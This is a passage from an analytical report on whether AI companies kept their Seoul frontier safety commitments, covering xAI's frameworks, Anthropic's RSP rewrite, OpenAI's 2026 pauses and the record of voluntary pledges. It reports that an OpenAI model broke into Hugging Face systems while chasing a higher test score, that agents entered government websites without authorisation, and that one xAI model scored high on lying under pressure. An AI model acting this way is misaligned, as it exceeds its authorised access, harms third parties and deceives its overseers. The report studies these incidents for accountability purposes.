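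Google's defenders can also argue that other signatories did worse, which is a fair objection to singling Google out but doesn't excuse its delay. When the letter appeared, xAI had only just published a safety report for Grok 4, a model it had released in July, and TIME still described the report as missing. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, according to Nolan. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", a defence that the pledge's own definition supports. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other apparent violations too and had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

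### xAI and the missing thresholds

xAI owed its framework by the Paris summit. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) bears the date on which the summit opened, 10 February. In a version dated ten days later, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an update within three months and expected the framework to apply only to future models "not currently in development". The thresholds were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside each, and xAI left the real numbers for a later version.

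Three months passed without an update. On 13 May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that the Midas Project had drawn attention to the missed deadline. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Fortune (2025) asked whether a card existed and received no answer. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, said on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no details of the results.

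The final framework and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are both dated 20 August. In the framework, xAI (2025) kept a limit on how often a model lies under pressure and added one on how often it answers restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It removed the draft's examples for dangerous knowledge and hacking skill. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that Grok 4's cyber results were well above those examples. Its biology results were also well above them. The table gives the scores for the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to developers, tested with its safeguards removed.

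| Test | Subject | Example threshold in the draft | Grok 4 | Comparison score given in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% | 35% (leading model, 2024) |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous cyber knowledge | 50% | 79% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 87% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 15% | 60% | 35.4% (best models, January 2025) |
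| BioLP-bench | Errors in lab protocols | 20% | 47% | 38.4% (human experts) |

The scores don't show that xAI crossed a threshold it had adopted, though they look damning. The draft's numbers were only examples, and the draft may not have covered Grok 4. Older models had also exceeded the example numbers on the first four tests. If those numbers were limits on what a model knows, they would have ruled out almost any competitive product. xAI may instead have meant them as limits on what a model will do with its safeguards on, in which case the Grok 4 scores are the wrong ones to compare. AI Lab Watch concedes that the draft is ambiguous on this.

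The stronger complaint is that xAI said it would set thresholds but set none for cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a review of the thresholds companies use, found that xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", an instruction to the model to decline clearly criminal requests. Commitment II calls for thresholds for severe risks, and xAI's own framework treats cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a severe risk.

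AI Lab Watch reported that xAI had not replied to its criticism. The closest thing to a reply is in the model card, where xAI argued that outside testing showed Grok 4 to be worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. This is a reasonable point, since a model can do well on a quiz about hacking and still be unable to break into a real network. But xAI did not say what result would have changed its mind, which a threshold should specify.

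The card first credited that testing to the UK AI Security Institute. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI removed the institute's name a day or two later, without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. It also removed a paragraph on the institute's findings, which included a plausible risk that Grok 4 without safeguards could help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. According to the paragraph, other leading models posed a similar risk. The reason for the deletion is unknown. After the changes, the card referred to "third-party testing" without naming the tester, and so gave less of the explanation that companies promised in commitment VIII.

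### A limit that lasted six days

xAI's limit on dishonesty, a rate below 50% on a test called MASK, soon failed in practice. Across 1,000 questions, MASK compares what a model answers under pressure with what it answers when asked neutrally. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes but gives the opposite answer in a neutral setting, it has lied.

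Grok 4 scored 43%, within the limit. Six days after the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (26 August 2025) reported a score of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI released the model anyway, explaining that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also noted that the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous capabilities.

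The watchdog AI Lab Watch noticed the discrepancy, and Drew reported it for the technology news site The Information in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch wrote in a postscript to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not directly acknowledged the breach. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an analysis for The Midas Project, Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger with coding agents, because they act on their own.

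xAI had better defences available. Its framework allows that a release's expected benefits may outweigh the risk shown by one benchmark, and the company might have argued that a small, fast coding model was not frontier AI under the pledge. It made neither argument in the card. The danger may also have been slight, since AI Lab Watch itself thinks MASK reveals almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Even so, this is the clearest breach in either case, because xAI chose the limit, ran the test and published the result. If Grok Code Fast 1 counts as frontier AI, the release also conflicts with commitment IV, under which a company proceeds only if the remaining risk stays below its threshold.

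### What governments did

In July 2025, before the open letter, the British minister Feryal Clark told MPs in her replies that signatories in general were expected to keep their agreements, but she did not assess whether Google had done so. Neither TIME nor Nolan reports any official response to the letter. Peter Kyle, who was science secretary at the time of the letter, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME notes that by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

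Both companies are based in the United States, whose government had little political interest in enforcing the pledge. Nolan and Kahn recall that Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris summit that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety. No U.S. government statement about the pledge appears in the press accounts of the two cases.

The simplest sanction would have been to remove a company from the list of signatories, which Britain keeps and could change without a new law. The UK government's official page records no removals, so Google, xAI and the signatories that never published a framework kept whatever credit comes from being listed. In February 2025 Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project had urged governments and civil society to stop companies that don't follow through on a safety promise from benefiting from the reputation it brings. The closest thing to an official answer is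 Clark's general reply, which named no company that had failed to publish a framework.

Removing a company from the list would release it from its commitment to produce a framework, and others might hesitate to sign a pledge that could end in public disgrace. The government would also need a fair way to decide who had broken the pledge, and the Google case shows how hard that would be. A minister could still say publicly that a particular company has missed the deadline.

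None of the published accounts of these cases mentions an official inquiry or a cancelled government contract. Officials may have complained in private, but any complaints had no visible consequences for the companies.

### What publicity changed

Google disclosed more as criticism grew, but the criticism may not have prompted every disclosure. The first model card came a week after Fortune's article, but it also came on the day Google moved the model from "experimental" to "preview", and the company had said all along that a report was coming. The naming of the testers is better evidence that criticism prompted disclosure. Google had left their names out of everything it published between April and June and had not answered an earlier press question about governments. It named the testers only when TIME was about to report on the letter.

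Google's later practice has been mixed. It gave the British institute early access to Gemini 3, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode for harder problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. If so, the public again had a frontier model before its safety report, though for seven days instead of 22.

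The change at xAI is easier to see. It released Grok 4 without a model card, but published its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September, *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the following April. All three include safety evaluations. xAI also seems to have fixed a specific fault. After it announced its safeguards, AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 still gave instructions for making a nerve agent, but about a week later the model no longer did.

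Publicity is only one possible reason for the new habit. xAI missed its deadline in May and, despite the attention that followed, did not publish a framework for another three months. From September, it also knew that a California law would soon require large developers to follow their own frameworks or risk a fine. xAI rewrote its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and stated in the opening paragraphs that it complied with the law (xAI, 2025). It issued another version in June (xAI, 2026).

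The dishonesty limit shows how a company can respond to criticism without becoming much safer. According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest or done just enough to pass. AI Lab Watch had warned that the score would mean less once a company began optimising for it.

Public criticism also affects some companies more than others. Outsiders could accuse xAI of breaking its limit only because it had set a number and published the result. A company with no framework can't be accused of breaking its own limit, and those companies have been the least responsive to criticism. Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, although the Midas Project had criticised it by name in February 2025. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's safety survey was already affecting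 discussions inside companies, and cited as evidence that more than half had answered the latest one. Mistral and xAI did not answer it.

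## Can a company rewrite its framework and still keep the pledge?

Companies can change most of their frameworks without breaking the pledge, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. It is less clear whether they can drop the promise to pause. In commitment IV, signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds, but the update clause lets their approaches evolve. This became a practical question on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the frameworks that had inspired the pledge.

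### Two readings of the update clause

The clause allows companies to change how they pursue the pledge's three outcomes, given "the evolving state of the science in this area". In AGORA's copy of the text, a phrase in brackets describes these approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII".

On a narrow reading, a company may replace a test, redraw a threshold or choose different safeguards, but it may not give up the promise to stop. The opening words support this reading, since they give scientific progress as the reason for change and do not mention competition or cost. The wording of the pause also supports it, because the companies "commit" to it outright. The governments presented the pledge this way at the launch. The UK government announced that the companies had committed not to develop or deploy models with risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, and did not suggest that they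 could later withdraw the promise. In the same announcement, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, welcomed the pledge as an agreement to set "red lines".

On a broad reading, a company may remove even the pause. The words in brackets define a company's approaches as everything in paragraphs I to VIII, and the pause is in paragraph IV. Only the three outcomes would stay fixed: effective risk management, accountability and appropriate transparency. A company that thought a pause would make the world less safe could drop it and argue that it was managing risk more effectively.

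The broad reading is awkward because it would let a company abandon all eight undertakings, including the thresholds and the duty to report, and remain in good standing by publishing an explanation. One objection to the narrow reading is that the drafters included paragraph IV in the brackets when they could have left it out. But in that paragraph companies also promise to set out the processes they will follow when a model reaches a threshold, and those processes can change while the promise to stop remains. The narrow reading is therefore better, though the wording leaves room for argument and the pledge doesn't appoint anyone to settle it.

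A company that deletes the pause from its framework has still pledged to pause, because the signatories made that promise directly to two governments. On the narrow reading, the company breaks the first part of commitment IV if its framework no longer contains a process for going ahead only when residual risk is below the threshold, but it breaks the pause commitment only if it goes on to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high.

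### What Anthropic promised before

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic wrote in it that the policy "helps satisfy" the Seoul commitments.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company could first use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also promised to compare any new model in training with the one that needed ASL-3 security, and to pause training if the new model was at least as capable. Anthropic expected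 that it would rarely need these stronger restrictions.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's contribution to the danger would be small. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

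The exception had grown over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the Centre for the Governance of AI published as their own views. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, less than five months after the company signed the pledge. Commitment IV has no exception for what competitors do, so Anthropic's framework was in tension with it well before 2026.

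### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not mention the Seoul commitments. The table compares its main provisions with those of version 2.2.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
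| Safeguards fall short | Restrict or withdraw the model, and pause training of comparable models | Publish an assessment of risks and benefits; promise delay only in two competitive situations |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the most advanced thresholds | Recommended to the industry |
| A case that risks from automated AI research are under control | Required once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Recommended to the industry, at a higher level of capability |
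| Notice to the American government | Promised when a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | Absent from the list of governance commitments |
| Regular risk reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model is deployed | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Outside review | Yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus review of a Risk Report's substance in limited cases |

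Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It still promises ASL-3 protection for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It weakened only promises about later, more powerful models.

The policy also departs from commitment IV's test for going ahead, which compares the residual risk with a threshold. Anthropic instead explains in a Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. A model could pass that test with risks above the threshold if Anthropic thought the benefits were large enough. The policy still lists thresholds, but crossing one no longer obliges the company to stop.

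Anthropic's new disclosures are substantial. A Risk Report covers every public model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, including at least those doing large-scale research on their own. It describes the threats, evidence and safeguards, and gives an overall judgement of the risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and safety research. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments.

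Outside reviewers may publish what they like about the report and about Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they protect confidential information. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

However, the policy requires this review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. For now, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Version 2.2 estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. Two years' progress in one would be a roughly 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35). Anthropic (2026) said when it released version 3.0 that its models did not yet require such a review, although it was already running trials.

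In its rewritten framework, Anthropic discloses more about how it weighs risks, which serves commitment VII, and explains in more detail what role outsiders play, which serves commitment VIII. But it gives up the part of commitment IV that would have limited what it could do.

### What the appendix promises about competitors

Anthropic kept some of its promises to delay. An appendix to version 3.0 of its framework covers three situations, two of which could require the company to hold back a model.

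| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while its lead lasts |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
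| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix contains no promise covering a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is where a pause would have the greatest downside. Both promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models, so a model could be dangerous in biology without being covered.

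Suppose Anthropic built a model that could help an expert team design a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, and found that it could not contain the risk. Suppose also that a rival with weaker safeguards was two months behind. Commitment IV would require Anthropic to stop, but version 3.0 of its framework would let it go ahead if it kept protections at least as strong as ASL-3, disclosed the remaining risk and explained why the benefits justified that risk. Anthropic might well decide to stop anyway, but the framework would not require it to.

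### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected thresholds to show clearly when models became dangerous, but its models fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments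 had also moved slowly, and a company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The update clause allows changes to reflect evolving science, and only the difficulty of testing clearly fits that description. That difficulty is a good reason to redraw a threshold or to treat doubtful cases as dangerous, as Anthropic says it did. It is a weaker reason to drop the commitment to pause, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is safe has more need to be able to stop.

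The argument about competition is stronger in practice than under the text. The Seoul commitments were an attempt at collective action. South Korea's science minister said at the launch that no single country or company could achieve AI safety alone, and sixteen companies promised together to stop at their thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and nobody checked the results, so the companies could not rely on one another, and a careful company had more to fear from pausing. Developers such as DeepSeek had not signed. Anthropic could have made this argument openly, but neither the new policy nor the announcement explains how the change fits with commitment IV.

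### Is a promise that can change still a promise?

Critics reply that a commitment that a company can change at will is not a promise. They argue that a pause commitment matters most when rivals are close behind and the company has a lot to lose by stopping. If the company can drop the commitment at that point, it was only ever describing its current plans. People who supported Anthropic or chose to work there because of the promise would have relied on something the company was free to take back.

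Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company always called the policy a living document and that the footnote about competitors was public. This fairly answers the claim that the change was a complete surprise. But Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave many people the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on version 3.0 of the policy, has said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

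Williams and Freund were somewhat negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception in the footnote, which would have given it a motive to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and disclose more. They prefer the last option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a commitment it won't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

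Even so, they expect that without the promise Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit commitment would have brought public scrutiny that a candid Risk Report will not. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure. They also think Anthropic could have kept more firm commitments without giving up much, such as requiring board approval before it deploys its most capable models. By Anthropic's own reasoning, they think, it should push harder for regulation.

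This is a persuasive case for preferring version 3.0 to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But it does not settle whether the company kept its Seoul pledge, which Williams and Freund do not consider. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly breaking it, and it meets the update clause's requirement to give reasons. On the narrow reading, the withdrawal still departs from commitment IV.

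Anthropic has revised the policy at least four more times. After readers questioned the wording, it clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it remained free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", according to its page of updates. In the appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. Neither statement replaces the old commitment, because a company is always free to pause and can strongly consider pausing without doing so.

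Some of the revisions tightened oversight. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed one safeguard: fully unredacted reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also changed the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic had already clarified in April. Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace constant. Either reading of the update clause allows this kind of change, since it adjusts a measurement and comes with an explanation.

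### Competitor clauses at other companies

Google DeepMind linked some of its safeguards to its rivals' actions before Anthropic did. In its February 2025 framework, it described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a narrower exception, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse than a general right to respond to competition, although OpenAI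 decides whether they are met. The exception still conflicts with the pledge if it lets OpenAI proceed with a model whose residual risk is above the threshold.

Apart from that exception, the framework contains a rule close to the pause commitment. If a model under development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In May 2026, the company added a separate document for legal requirements in California and Europe, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it also expects to keep revising. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. But by August it considered the original version, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according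 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The update clause is meant for this sort of scientific change, which could lead to either stricter or looser rules.

Meta has replaced its 2025 framework, with its commercial limit on protection against theft, altogether.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that four leading companies had weakened or voided their pause pledges. Anthropic's own text supports this finding. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had adopted their clauses about competitors at least ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, so the finding does not show that the other companies were following Anthropic's lead.

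Companies have also weakened commitments without explanation, which SaferAI covered in part of its 2025 study. xAI, for example, dropped the example thresholds for dangerous knowledge that were in its draft. Unexplained changes are easier to judge than Anthropic's, because even on the broad reading, the update clause requires a company to publish its reasons. Anthropic gave up more than most companies but explained itself more fully, so a grader who checked only for published reasons would rank it above a company that had softened one sentence without explanation.

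### The pauses of 2026

Companies weakened their promises to pause in the same year that OpenAI stopped some of its work twice and Anthropic delayed training its next model.

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and the company announced it on 18 August. It followed a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources into safety work. Fortune (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, and connected the decision to Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI had classed as a Critical cybersecurity risk, and to the Preparedness Framework's rule for that level.

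This is the closest any company has come to carrying out commitment IV as written. A model reached a threshold that the company had set in advance, and the company stopped part of its work so that it could improve the safeguards. The framework may not have been the only cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said by the end of July that the break-in forced the company to pause training. That was a week before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but that the break-in had made them more urgent.

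The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. It came after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the second in three months. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

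During the pause, OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such documents would give an outside checker something to examine. For the September pause, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own statement that its safeguards were good enough to resume.

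On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The essay continued one from September that called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

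Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to accept some of the disadvantage it had warned about in February. It also shows that a company can withstand a short pause it chooses itself, but it provides little evidence about whether one could withstand an open-ended pause, which commitment IV could require.

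The essay also did some of the advocacy that Williams and Freund had asked for. According to the outline in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the essay's principles for AI legislation include testing and auditing, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and evaluators inside companies with the same kind of access as employees.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

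In the widely reported explanations, neither company said the Seoul commitments required its restraint. OpenAI based its August explanation on its own framework, and in the paragraph announcing the delay, Amodei referred only to a standard that Anthropic had recently set for itself.

The difference between the two frameworks would have mattered more if the companies had carried on. If OpenAI had kept training in August, its employees and the board committee that oversees the framework could have pointed to a written rule. Outsiders could have done the same, but only because OpenAI had told them that Astra had reached the Critical level. If Anthropic had begun pretraining in November as planned, nobody outside the company would have known that it was considering a higher standard. Its employees can report breaches of its policy anonymously, but they would have had no clear breach to report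 unless one of the appendix's two conditions for delay applied. Anyone relying on the Seoul text would have had to show that the residual risk was above a threshold, using evidence held by the company. The British and South Korean governments could have requested that evidence but not demanded it.

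## Do pledges of this kind change behaviour without enforcement?

Pledges without penalties can change what companies do, but there is little good evidence that they usually do. Sixteen companies made similar promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and researchers found public evidence for only about half of what the average company had promised. In the American chemical industry, members of a voluntary safety programme improved no faster than companies outside it. AI companies signed three more pledges between September and December 2026, one of which includes a commitment to outside audits, which the Seoul commitments lack.

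### How a pledge could work without penalties

Pledges without enforcement are usually said to work through reputation. Critics can attack a company more easily for breaking a public promise than for never making one, and customers, recruits and officials may take notice. Published scores make companies easier to compare. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, cite research on Ranking Digital Rights, an index that has scored technology and telecoms companies on users' rights since 2015. That research drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material. It is less direct evidence that the companies changed their behaviour.

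A written promise also gives employees something to cite when they object to a rushed release, though they still need managers who will listen. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models months before one of the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier, but they give employees nobody outside the company to take such concerns to.

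Investors have their own reasons to care about safety. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbot, according to Duball. Prospective shareholders might well ask how good the safeguards are. But this pressure comes more from the courts than from any pledge. The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, relies on a computer fraud law.

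A pledge can also work as a template. A company that has never written a safety framework learns from it what one should contain, and its managers can see that competitors have agreed to write one too. The Seoul commitments probably helped in this way, since as many as nine of the twelve published frameworks came after them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has since published technical reports on how to implement such frameworks.

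Finally, legislators can use a pledge as a first draft of a law, so a pledge could succeed even if the companies that signed it did very little. The companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Several laws now require the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul.

### How it could fail

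The classic problem is free riding, in which a company benefits from other companies' efforts without making its own. Suppose twenty developers each spend $10 million a year on safety, and each $10 million raises public trust in the industry enough to earn every developer an extra $1 million. If all twenty spend the money, each gains $20 million for its $10 million. But a company that quietly stops saves $10 million and loses only $1 million, because the other nineteen are still paying.

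A fine of more than $9 million would remove the temptation. Damage to the company's own reputation could do the same, but only if outsiders could tell it had stopped. The temptation to break the pause commitment is stronger than in this example, for the competitive reasons Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause.

Vague wording makes free riding harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments, two researchers judged every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (about 76%). Wang and colleagues identified ambiguous wording as a main source of the disagreements. The two researchers were trying to apply the text fairly, while a company judging itself has a strong incentive to choose the most convenient reading.

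Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. They add that even a well-meaning company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on suppliers or competitors, because voluntary measures rarely reorganise a market.

A government can also get credit for a voluntary pledge, and may then feel less need to legislate. Duball describes the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump continues to oppose. A pledge can therefore become the first draft of a law or a reason not to pass one, depending largely on whether the government already wanted to legislate.

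### What companies did after their promises to the White House

The White House commitments are the closest comparison with the Seoul commitments. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored all sixteen companies on their own publications up to the end of 2024.

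The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

| Promise | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team the model for every type of risk named in the text | 2 |
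| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also served their business. Developers want customers to know what their models can do, so they would probably have published their models' capabilities anyway. They did worse on detecting insider threats, which costs money and wins few customers.

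Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on security for model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best performers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two of the three indicators. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but its counts fit 17%. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

The scores can understate or overstate what companies do. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details private. But companies could also score well without doing much. The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no models for generating them passed automatically. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do make such models.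 Meta earned a point for protecting children because it partners with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Working out what the pledge caused is harder, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that never signed. Its automated search also looked for company actions since the start of 2023, which could include steps companies took before they pledged.

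The differences between signatories suggest that much of the good behaviour predated the pledges. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices already suited the commitments. They recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they have done, partly to show what they changed.

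MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern in an earlier check, which Wang and colleagues summarise. A year after the first signing, six of the seven original companies told the magazine what they had done. They could show some progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information or reporting publicly.

These results apply directly to the eight best practices in the Seoul preamble, which match the eight White House commitments almost one for one, from red-teaming to using AI to help address the world's greatest challenges. Ten of the sixteen companies scored also signed the Seoul commitments, and their scores average 63%. All ten except NVIDIA had signed in Seoul before the scoring period ended, so by then they had made many of the same promises twice.

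The study is a much poorer guide to the numbered Seoul commitments, because the White House text contained no thresholds, no promise to pause and no request to publish a framework by a set date. A dated promise to publish a document is easier to check than most of what the White House asked for, so companies may have taken it more seriously.

### What happened in the chemical industry

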